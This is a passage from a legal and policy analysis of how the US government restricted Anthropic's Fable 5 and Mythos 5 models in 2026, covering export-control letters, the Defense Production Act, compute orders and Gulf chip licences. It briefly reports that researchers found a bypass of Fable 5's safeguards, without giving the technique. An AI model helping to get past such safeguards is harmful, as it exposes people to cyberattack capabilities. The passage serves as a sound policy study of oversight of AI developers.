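On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick asking what evidence he had, whether other companies' models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). They wanted answers by 26 June. That day Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter exempting a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether,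 and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

| | From 12 June | From 26 June | From 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 for foreign customers | Licence required | Licence required | No licence |
| Mythos 5 for approved organisations and their foreign staff | Licence required for any foreign person | No licence | No licence |
| Anthropic's own foreign staff | Licence required for both models | No licence for Mythos 5; still required for Fable 5 | No licence |

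For four days, then, the letters let Anthropic's foreign employees use the version with fewer safeguards but not the one with more.

The withdrawal came with conditions. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the customer that sued, lists three. Anthropic had committed to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future model releases, and to tell the government about malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or "should circumstances change". Lutnick did not define what would count as a breach or a change in circumstances.

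Anthropic's public list is more detailed. The company promised to give designated officials early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the models' safeguards, so that the officials could test both before release. It also promised to notify the government of significant bypasses, set aside computing power for government research and help write a voluntary industry standard. Much of this extended work that Anthropic had already been doing with the government for nearly two years.

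Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks ordinary users' harmless coding requests more often. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce". That description is fair because one side can end the settlement by deciding that circumstances have changed.

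### The legal basis

BIS had used is-informed letters for years, mostly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, they often came before a broader public rule. It was new for a letter to restrict an AI model already in use and to cover all foreign nationals anywhere.

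Lutnick cited two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is § 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which deals with emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. The text in the U.S. Code requires the commerce secretary to control exports of such technology and allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", which is close to a description of an is-informed letter.

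However, the power covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection sets up an interagency process for identifying technologies, which must include public notice and comment. The House members asked whether Commerce had done this for the two models. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, because is-informed letters do not follow the procedure for licence applications, in which other departments must sign off (S&P Global, 2026). That did not address the members' question about whether the government had identified the technology before controlling it. Commerce might point to a 2018 notice that invited comments on AI as a possible emerging technology, but that notice covered the whole field and made no decision about any particular model.

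The other provision is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations. BIS wrote it in 2021 to carry out Congress's instruction to control assistance to foreign military intelligence services (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021)). It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that they will end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia and Venezuela. BIS presumes it will refuse licence applications (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*).

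Lutnick wrote that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). That concern fits the regulation, but requiring a licence for a schoolteacher in Toronto fits it less well. Commerce could answer that the regulation is about diversion, and that a Chinese officer could reach an online model as easily through an account opened in Toronto as through one opened in Beijing. This is a sensible reading of "diversion", but it gives the word "specific" almost no effect.

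Both provisions apply only if Anthropic was exporting something. Nobody had shipped the models abroad, so for people inside the United States the letter relied on the deemed-export rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that this rule treats a release of technology or source code to a foreign person as an export to that person's latest country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons, so the rule covers a Brazilian engineer on a work visa but not one with a green card.

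Lutnick's letter covered both the engineer on the visa who opens the file containing a model's weights and a lawyer on the same kind of visa who asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract. The engineer's access looks like a release of technology, because the weights are the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with them and enough computing power can run a copy. The lawyer gets a paragraph of text, and the weights stay on the server.

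### Whether answering a prompt is an export

In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if the foreigner receives no source code or technology. Mayer Brown says businesses relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the agency's website when the letter went out. In 2016 BIS added that potential access to technology is not, by itself, a release of it.

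Congress was also working on a bill that assumes BIS lacks this power. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to people who use controlled items remotely. It passed the House by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). It then went to the Senate Banking Committee. On 25 June, with Fable 5 still offline, FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) supported the bill and was still urging Congress to close what it called a dangerous loophole in the law, though much of that loophole was already closed if the letter was valid.

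Neither the opinions nor the bill proves that Commerce lacked the power. An agency can change its reading of its own rules if it explains why, although Lutnick gave no explanation. Congress sometimes passes a law to remove doubt about a power that already exists. The bill's Senate sponsors say only that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address remote access" (Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025)), not that the Act excludes it. Still, the opinions and the bill together mean that Commerce was claiming a power that almost everybody, apparently including BIS, had thought it did not have.

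Commerce could try to get around the problem by arguing that enough access to a model amounts to handing it over, because a rival can ask it huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing it to Claude, so the risk is real. The *Harvard Law Review* essay replies that the regulations already deal with a similar case. Engineers can work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule exempts the finished program. Distillation also takes so many queries that it would justify limiting bulk use, but not stopping the lawyer with her contract.

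Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, offers a better theory for the government. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for conducting cyberattacks. If a model gives a foreign user instructions for building such software, the answer could be the export. This theory avoids the question of whether using a model counts as releasing it, because the user clearly receives the answer. But it would support an order against dangerous answers, whereas Lutnick's letter named the models.

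The objections to the letter also have weaknesses. The regulations exempt published software, and the *Harvard Law Review* essay suggests that Anthropic might have claimed this exemption because so many people use Fable 5. That claim would conflict with the argument that users never receive the model, since Anthropic has hardly published something users have not received. The exemption would also be hard to claim for Mythos 5, which Anthropic never offered to the public.

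A free-information argument looks stronger. US sanctions law forbids the government to restrict "informational materials", such as books and films. According to the essay, the export regulations lack this limit. However, § 4817 bars controls under that section on any technology described in the sanctions-law exemption, so the limit may apply because Lutnick chose § 4817. No court has decided whether a chatbot's answers are informational materials.

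Commerce's authority was therefore weakest over the customers, who lost the most, and strongest over the small group of foreign Anthropic employees who handle the weights.

### The security case

The officials had good reason to worry about this model. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model behind a layer of safeguards, so a broad enough bypass would give the public something close to Mythos 5. Anthropic has also said that someone will probably find such a bypass eventually. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds the government's position persuasive, arguing that officials should stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. Anthropic could restore an interrupted service within days, but nobody could take back an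 attack tool once a foreign intelligence service had it.

The evidence about the bypass is much less alarming. Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. It says that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws. It also says that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single demonstration of an exploit. If Anthropic is right, Chinese military intelligence could have got the same results from a Chinese model. According to Spencer Fane, more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

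Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they address only part of the concern. Amazon's researchers showed that the safeguards had a gap, and the government could reasonably ask what else might get through it. Anthropic replies that it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and that the bypass got past only these extra blocks. It also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's own testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If the center thought that of the old safeguards, the shutdown is hard to justify, but the public has only Anthropic's word for what the center concluded.

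Kessler gave Congress little further explanation. When asked about a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House, he neither confirmed nor denied it. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter as proof that he had been right to remove Anthropic from the Pentagon. Both made the letter look like a continuation of the same dispute. But there is a more innocent explanation. If Sacks's account is accurate, Anthropic was the only developer that had refused officials' request to withdraw a model.

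### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic did not challenge the letter in court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did. The San Jose, California, company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and was building Fable 5 into its product. Some of its programmers are Canadians who work from Canada. Legion sued on 23 June in the federal trial court in Washington, describing the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime.

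Legion argued that no existing export classification covers cloud access to a model, and that the letter exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. It also raised the exemption for informational materials. Congress has shielded decisions under the Act from the usual judicial review, so the claim that Lutnick had acted entirely outside the Act was probably Legion's best chance of getting a court to review the letter. Judges rarely accept such claims, but one against a letter that contradicts the agency's own published opinions would have been promising.

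Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports, so no judge ruled on the question. Commerce therefore avoided a defeat and a precedent, and it can send the same kind of letter again. It might well avoid a ruling next time too, because a shutdown of two or three weeks can hurt a company but usually ends before a court can decide a new question of law.

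### Foreign researchers and a training run

Training a model inside the United States is not an export, so BIS cannot use export law to order a developer to switch off a cluster in Texas. A training run split between data centres in two countries would be easier to stop because the developer would have to send the weights across the border.

The June letter reached further than that because it covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Lutnick could write a similar letter naming a model still in training, provided he knew it existed. His legal case would be stronger than it was against Anthropic's customers, because the people who train a model work directly with its weights and source code. He would still have to connect the employees to one of his two provisions. He would struggle to show an unacceptable risk that a vetted Canadian engineer will pass the model to Russian military intelligence.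 Section 4817 does not require him to show that risk, but it would still be an open question whether anyone has properly identified the technology.

To estimate how badly this would hurt a training run, suppose a developer has 120 people working on a run with 60 days left. Ten jobs are essential, such as restarting the cluster after a hardware failure, and each has two people on the team who can do it. Let s be the share of the team who are foreign persons, meaning neither citizens nor permanent residents. All these figures are assumptions, including the values of s in the table.

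If progress depended entirely on the number of staff, the remaining time would grow from 60 days to 60 / (1 − s) days. The chance that both people who can do a particular job are foreign persons is s², so the chance that at least one of the ten jobs has nobody left to do it is 1 − (1 − s²)¹⁰.

| Assumed share of foreign persons | People barred | Added delay | Chance that an essential job is uncovered | The same with three people per job |
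|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 7 days | 10% | 1% |
| 30% | 36 | 26 days | 61% | 24% |
| 50% | 60 | 60 days | 94% | 74% |

At 30 percent, the developer loses 36 people overnight and probably has nobody left to do at least one essential job, which could interrupt the run. But the figures in the delay column are probably too high, because computers do most of the work once a run has started. The developer could also borrow Americans from other teams, and a developer that expected the letter could train a third person for each job.

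Unlike Anthropic in June, the developer would not have to shut everything down. Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign, but an employer has to check its workers' right to work in the United States and can find out who is a citizen or permanent resident. It could cut off the others and continue the run. The run would be slower and more fragile. It might also be less safe because, as Rozenshtein points out, a control on weights could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. He adds that over time it would make foreign talent very hard to recruit. Lutnick may have seen the difficulty, since he exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos 5 controls on 26 June, before he restored public access.

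The letter might do more to discourage a run than to interrupt it. If the developer cannot let any foreigner use the finished model, it may be unable to sell the model to anyone until it can check users' nationality. That would reduce V, the value of finishing the run in the formula from the first section, but not to zero, because the developer's American employees could still use the model internally, for example to help design the next one.

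The 18 days are also a poor guide to how long the controls would last for a defiant developer, because Anthropic got its models back by cooperating. If a company ignored a halt order, officials would have strong reason to keep the controls in place until the run stopped.

### Refusing a contract and obeying an order

Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms in February and then sued the Pentagon and more than a dozen other agencies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*. In June it obeyed Commerce's order the same evening, though it said publicly that it disagreed. The most obvious difference is that the Pentagon had offered a contract, which any company may legally turn down, whereas continuing to serve foreign users after Lutnick's letter could have been a crime. If Sacks is right, Anthropic had also just refused an informal request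 to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and withdrew it only after the order.

Anthropic also said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had called for such a power in an essay days earlier. He objected to the evidence and the procedure rather than the power itself, and a developer that rejects the power might be quicker to fight.

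Negotiating was also faster. The controls ended after 18 days, while Anthropic had waited 27 days for its first court order against the Pentagon's measures, even though its legal case there was much stronger.

The letter was especially awkward for the administration because it imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic ten days after an executive order had promised a voluntary system. The order, dated 2 June, directed agencies to create a framework for developers to share their most capable models with the government up to 30 days before release and agree on "trusted partners" for early access. It gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests for deciding which models the framework covers. According to Spencer Fane, the order expressly disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Anthropic says it had worked with the government on this approach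 for ten weeks.

OpenAI agreed to its staged release of GPT-5.6 although it had received no letter and no law required it to wait. It announced the release on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's partial exemption, after showing the government what the models could do and naming the first partners. According to Mayer Brown, OpenAI called this a "short-term step" while it and the government worked out a repeatable process. Axios reports that OpenAI also described the government's reviews as unsustainable.

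Kessler came close to confirming that such requests are backed by a threat. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that his agency had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of a model, and that developers tempted to skip the voluntary route now knew this. He spoke after OpenAI had made its decision, so his answer doesn't show what persuaded the company, but any developer planning a release since then has been warned.

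On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. If a company violated it, the government would have to use levers like the June letter.

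## The Defense Production Act and the threat to use it

In February 2026, Hegseth threatened Anthropic with two measures that would have opposite effects. A supply-chain risk designation would keep the company's products out of the military, while the Defense Production Act could force the company to supply them on the Pentagon's terms.

Congress passed the Act in September 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began, so that the president could direct private industry to serve the national defence. Unlike most of the government's levers, the Act can legally require a company to do work it has refused.

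### How a rated order works

Title I of the Act gives the president two powers. The priority power is the basis for rated orders, and he can use it for any order he considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The allocation power lets him decide how industry distributes materials, services and facilities. Presidents have delegated both powers to cabinet departments. The Commerce Department runs the system for most industrial goods and services, under rules in 15 CFR part 700.

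A rated order includes a priority rating, a delivery date, the buyer's signature and a certification that the purchase is for national defence. The two ratings are DO, which goes ahead of ordinary commercial orders, and DX, which goes ahead of both. If a factory building radios for an airline receives a DO order from the Army and cannot finish both on time, the airline has to wait. The factory must also put the rating on the orders it places with its own suppliers. The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 rated orders a year, and nearly all are routine.

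A company normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, though an emergency order can require an answer within hours. It must reject an order it cannot fill on time and tell the buyer when it could deliver. It may also reject an order on several other grounds, and three of them matter for AI:

- The buyer will not meet the company's regularly established terms of sale or payment.
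- The company does not supply the item or perform the service.
- The company makes the item only for its own use and has not filled an order for it in two years.

However, the rules let Commerce direct a company to accept an order despite these grounds.

Section 707 of the Act forbids a company to charge more for a rated order than for a comparable ordinary one, or to impose different terms on it. The section also protects the company from damages for what it does to comply, even if a court later finds the order invalid. The airline waiting for its radios could not recover damages from the company for a delay that the Army's order caused.

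If a company rejects a rated order, the buyer can ask Commerce for help, and Commerce can issue a directive. If the company defies the directive, the Justice Department can prosecute or ask a federal court for an injunction. The maximum penalty under the Act for a wilful violation of Title I is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. General federal sentencing law raises the maximum fine for a company to $200,000, or twice what it gained from the offence. Even the higher fine could be trivial for a frontier developer, so the more serious penalty is a prison sentence for an executive.

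A company determined to refuse can therefore make the government go to court before it has to comply. Its legal position is also better than under export controls, because Congress exempted regulations under the Defense Production Act from the usual rulemaking procedure but not from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review.

### Information and voluntary agreements

Section 705 lets the government demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony when it needs them to administer the Act. The government can also use the section to study whether American industry can support the national defence. Wilful refusal carries the same $10,000 fine or year in prison. BIS uses the section to survey whole industries. In November 2026, BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to 3D printing for defence, which Newsroom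 America says falls under the Act.

Section 708 lets the government bring competitors together to solve a defence problem through voluntary agreements. Coordinating production may break antitrust law, so a company that keeps to an approved agreement has a legal defence against antitrust suits and prosecutions. The attorney general must first find, after consulting the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work. The defence fails if the company used the agreement as cover for deliberately breaking antitrust law.

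### A law that keeps expiring

Most of the Act's provisions expire unless Congress renews them. Congress has done so at least 53 times since 1950, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, but let them lapse from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. It has since extended them to 30 January 2026, then to 30 September, and then to 11 December. The last extension was one clause in a long spending bill (Congressional Record, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 September, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

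The Act was in force in late November 2026 but due to expire within weeks. The House's version of the annual defence bill would renew it through 2031, but it passed by only 216 votes to 212, as Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA* reports.

A few provisions are permanent. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists them, and they include sections 707 and 708.

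| Part of the Act | What it allows | Position after 11 December 2026 without a renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Title I | Rated orders and allocation | Lapses |
| Title II | Taking private property for defence | Expired in 1953 |
| Title III | Purchases, loans and grants to expand production | Lapses |
| Section 705 | Demanding information | Its text lets the government use it for two more years |
| Section 707 | Protection for companies that comply | Continues |
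| Section 708 | Voluntary agreements with an antitrust defence | Continues |

Because Title II has expired, the Act no longer lets officials seize a developer's data centre or model, which matters for a halt order. President Harry Truman tried to seize the country's steel mills in 1952 without relying on a statute, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

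### The 2023 reporting rule

President Joe Biden was the first to use the Act on AI models. In an executive order of 30 October 2023, he told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training, or planning to train, the most powerful models. They had to describe their training plans and how they protected the finished model from theft, and report the results of safety tests. The order covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running at 40 percent of its top speed, would pass that total in about 29 days.

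Biden relied on section 705. His administration argued that the government cannot judge what industry can do for the national defence without knowing what its most capable models can do and whether a foreign spy could steal them. Critics replied that Congress wrote the Act to help the government obtain goods, and that Biden was using a power to study industry in order to regulate it. Both arguments have some force. The section expressly allows studies of industrial capability, and a model that can find software vulnerabilities is plainly relevant to defence. But a standing duty to report safety tests looks more like supervision than a study of industry.

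No court settled the matter. In September 2024, BIS proposed a permanent rule that would have required quarterly reports on activity planned for the next six months, but it never finalized the rule. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

Under the reporting rule, a government considering a halt order could learn about a training run before it started. The rule could not have stopped the run, and Biden's order did not require anyone to wait for approval. Section 705 still exists, so another president could restore the requirement without a new statute as long as Congress keeps the Act in force.

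### Could the Pentagon have compelled Anthropic?

Title I is the only part of the Act that lets the government make an unwilling company fill an order. Hegseth's threat could have meant that the Pentagon would order the existing Claude Gov model without the two disputed limits on its use, or that it would order Anthropic to retrain the model to stop refusing certain tasks.

#### The same model without the limits

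The first demand would have required almost no engineering, because the limits existed mainly on paper.

The government could argue that Anthropic already sold the product and could clearly deliver it. The Act exists for suppliers who would rather not sell, and it would be little use in a war if a steelmaker could accept a rated order on condition that nobody used the steel for tanks. On this view, "terms of sale or payment" covers matters such as price, credit and delivery, but not restrictions on what the buyer does with the product afterwards.

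Anthropic could answer that software companies sell permission to use a product, so the permitted uses are part of what the customer buys. On this argument, a buyer who rejects the limits on use is rejecting the regular terms of sale, which is a ground for refusing the order. Section 707 also supports the company to some extent. It entitles the government to the terms that comparable customers get, but not to better ones, and Anthropic was already offering the Pentagon looser terms than it gave ordinary customers.

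Commerce could try to end this argument by directing Anthropic to accept the order anyway. The courts would then have to decide whether the statute itself allows the government to set the contract's terms. It authorizes the president to require "acceptance and performance" of orders but does not specify who sets their terms.

#### A retrained model

An order to retrain Claude would be harder to defend. Anthropic did not sell a version without those refusals, and a company may reject an order for an item it does not supply. Anthropic could also argue that forcing its staff to train a model to answer differently is compelled speech. That argument is untested, and the government would reply that it was buying a tool for its own use.

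The government has two useful precedents for ordering something new under the Act. In the 1960s it used the Act to obtain Agent Orange, a herbicide for the Vietnam War, from chemical companies, and the military prescribed the formula. The companies later faced veterans' claims, and in *Hercules v. United States* (1996) the Supreme Court refused to make the government reimburse them. In March 2020 Trump invoked the Act to make General Motors produce ventilators, which the company had never sold.

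Neither case is very close to Anthropic's. The chemical companies already made the ingredients of Agent Orange, and General Motors was already preparing to build ventilators with a manufacturer that knew how to make them. In Anthropic's case, a court would be dealing with a company that objected to the product itself.

The Act also excludes employment contracts from the priority power. The government can give Anthropic an order, but it cannot use that power to make a particular researcher stay and carry it out. Few people know how to retrain a frontier model, and they are harder to replace than steelworkers. If enough of them resigned, the company might be unable to comply even if it wanted to.

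The Pentagon therefore had a plausible case for demanding the existing model and a much weaker one for demanding a different model.

#### Why the threat went no further

No official is known to have explained publicly why Hegseth did not use the Act. The simplest explanation is that Trump had told agencies to drop Anthropic's products. The Pentagon could hardly argue in court that it needed Claude badly enough to override Anthropic's terms while telling its contractors that Claude was too dangerous to use.

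The Act might still have been useful during the six-month phase-out, since an order for more of the same service on the same terms would have been an ordinary use of Title I. But the Pentagon had no need to compel Anthropic, which had offered to help with the move to another supplier. Officials may also have feared losing a test case, because a ruling against them could have encouraged other companies to contest rated orders, which the Pentagon depends on every day.

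The government can use the Act to influence companies without issuing a formal order. During the Vietnam War, officials informally pressed aircraft makers to put military work first, which Title I empowered the government to require. McDonnell Douglas delivered dozens of airliners late to Eastern Air Lines, and Eastern sued. In 1976 a federal appeals court held that the government's informal demands could excuse the delay. A company that complies with such demands may therefore have a defence if its customers sue, which reduces the financial risk of complying.

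### Munitions, pipelines and coal

In June 2026, days after the Commerce Department's letter took two of Anthropic's models offline, Trump invoked section 708 for companies that make munitions. The Iran war had reduced American stockpiles, and in his memo he blamed fragile supply chains and limited production capacity (Edwards, 2026, *Michael Cadenazzi*). He delegated the authority to Hegseth, who had just dismissed talk of a munitions crisis as "a manufactured story".

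CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge of industrial policy, said he wanted the "collective wisdom of all the assembled companies". Trump's use of the Act lets the companies work together in ways that might otherwise count as anticompetitive. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* says the plan had been in development for nine months. AI developers that wanted similar antitrust cover to slow development together might face a similar wait.

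The administration has also used the Act to pay for energy projects. Republicans put $1 billion towards its use in their 2025 budget law. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes funding of up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants, up to $75 million for a coal export terminal in California and $42 million for a gas pipeline to New York. On 22 October Trump added oil production and refining to the activities he considers essential to national defence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.

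*The Defense Production Act* (Grabow 2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, criticizes presidents of both parties for turning a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy. The spending supports Grabow's point about how broadly the government can interpret "national defense". But the recipients wanted the money, and the munitions makers can stay out of a voluntary agreement, so these cases show little about how the Act would work against a company that refuses to cooperate.

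### Using the allocation power to stop a training run

The Defense Production Act was written to get things made, but the government can also use it to stop production. Under the Commerce Department's allocation rules, a directive can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or forbid it to use particular materials, services or facilities. Commerce can also cap the amount of a resource for a given use.

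The government has used the allocation power this way before. In October 1950 officials banned most new construction of places for amusement and recreation, such as bowling alleys, to save building materials for defence. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency held back exports of respirators, surgical masks and gloves to keep them for Americans.

Commerce could in theory declare advanced AI chips scarce and forbid a developer to use more than a certain number for training. Such an order would stop a run directly, and the developer could not simply accept a loss of sales and carry on. It would also face several legal obstacles:

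- Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. He must also find that the government cannot meet its defence needs in another way without causing significant disruption and hardship in that market.
- Commerce's rules generally reserve allocation for cases where rated orders would not secure enough supply or would badly disrupt the economy.
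- The rules require Commerce to spread the burden fairly among suppliers, without making one company give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. An order aimed at a single developer would be difficult to reconcile with this.

The government's motive would also create a legal problem. In 1950 and 2020, officials wanted the materials and masks for other users, whereas a halt order would be meant to stop the chips' current use. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so the government could argue that keeping chips away from a model capable of attacking the power grid promotes national defence. But if officials claimed a chip shortage only because they feared the model, a judge might reject the order as a pretext. The Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census for a similar reason in 2019, after finding that the Commerce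 Department's stated reason for it was contrived.

Electricity might offer a better case because regional shortages are real. The Energy Department has its own rules for allocating energy under the Act, and cutting a data centre's supply would stop training at once unless the site had backup power. But fairness would again be a problem. The department would have to justify making one data centre bear the whole shortage, and if it instead cut power to every large data centre in the region, it would also interrupt the banks, hospitals and government agencies that use them.

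### Filling a cluster with government work

Officials could also try to block a developer's training run by ordering the computing capacity it needs. Suppose the government places a rated order for all the capacity of a 100,000-chip cluster for 30 days. If the order is valid, the cluster's owner must put the government's work first, which leaves no capacity for the training run. The Institute for Law & AI suggested something similar in 2024. No government is known to have attempted this.

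The order would use 100,000 × 24 × 30 = 72 million chip-hours. Rental prices vary with chip type and contract length, so the table shows the cost at three assumed prices.

| Assumed price per chip-hour | Cost per day | 30 days | 90 days | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $4.8 million | $144 million | $432 million | $1.75 billion |
| $3 | $7.2 million | $216 million | $648 million | $2.63 billion |
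| $5 | $12 million | $360 million | $1.08 billion | $4.38 billion |

At $3, a month costs $216 million, which is small relative to the Pentagon's budget but large relative to the funds set aside under the Act. The $1 billion from the 2025 law would last 139 days. If the Energy Department spends everything it has promised to the projects that Roll Call lists, at most $408 million would remain, enough for 57 days. Officials would probably have to find the money in another budget.

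The payment would also buy only a delay. Developers regularly save a copy of a model during training, so they can resume from there when the government's order ends. They might also have other chips to continue with in the meantime. If the government takes G chips for D days from a developer that has N comparable chips available for the run, the delay is roughly D × G / N days. A developer with 300,000 chips that loses 100,000 of them for 30 days falls behind by about 10 days. This assumes the developer can easily rearrange the run, which may be difficult if the chips are in different places.

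The government would need enough real work to fill the cluster's 100,000 chips, because Commerce's rules forbid anyone to use a rated order to get more of an item than they need, or to get it sooner than they need it. Officials might search widely used software for security flaws, which could occupy many chips, but they would need the programs and staff ready on the first day. Classified work would be harder, because an ordinary commercial cluster may not have permission to handle it.

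Whether a developer can refuse the order depends largely on who owns the cluster. A developer that trains only on its own machines and has not rented them to anyone for two years can refuse because the computing is for its own use. If it has rented out 20,000 of its 100,000 chips, the rules require it to accept rated orders for about that much capacity. Commerce could direct it to give up the rest, but the developer could then ask a court whether the Act was meant to cover a company's private equipment.

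A developer that rents its chips has less protection. The government would send the order to the cloud company, which would have trouble claiming that it does not supply the service because it sells computing to the public. Section 707 would protect the cloud company if the developer sued it for breach of contract. Anthropic rents much of its computing from Amazon and Google, so the government could interrupt one of its training runs without sending Anthropic an order. The developer's best response would be to challenge the order itself in court, and a judge could suspend it within days if the work ordered looked like a pretext.

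## Export licences for AI chips in the Gulf

Export licences give US officials a say over chips that a company has yet to receive, unlike the Defense Production Act, which applies to chips it already has. The licences only cover chips going outside the United States. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia plan some of the world's largest AI data centres, with American developers among the tenants. Almost all the chips they want come from Nvidia, and most of those need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

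### Why a data centre in Riyadh needs American permission

Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, but BIS controls their export under the foreign direct product rule, even when a server goes from Taipei to Abu Dhabi without entering the United States. The rule covers goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Buyers can't avoid the controls by switching to AMD or Qualcomm, because those companies' chips need the same approvals, as EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026) points out.

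In October 2023 BIS extended its chip controls beyond China because it feared that Chinese buyers would get chips through other countries. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) puts the number of countries covered before November 2026 at about 40. BIS chose them from its existing lists. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were covered partly because both were already listed over missile technology concerns.

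The company sending the chips normally applies for the licence. That could be Nvidia, a server maker such as Dell, or a cloud company shipping machines to its own site. BIS estimates that submitting an application takes 29.7 minutes, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The decision takes longer because the Defense, State and Energy departments can also review the application. A 1995 executive order gives the government 90 days to settle an application or send it to the president, not counting time officials spend waiting for more information or for assurances from a foreign government.

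BIS considers who will own the chips, who will use them and how likely they are to end up somewhere else. It can attach conditions to a licence, such as physical security, limits on who may use the computing power and regular reports. It can also revise, suspend or revoke a licence without notice. Officials can often block an export just by not answering the application, which leaves the applicant without a decision to challenge.

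### What the Gulf was promised

Trump and the UAE's president unveiled an AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 5-gigawatt site, starting with a 1-gigawatt data centre. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. G42, the UAE's leading AI company, heads the project's consortium. OpenAI is to be a tenant of the first phase, Stargate UAE, whose other partners include Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026.

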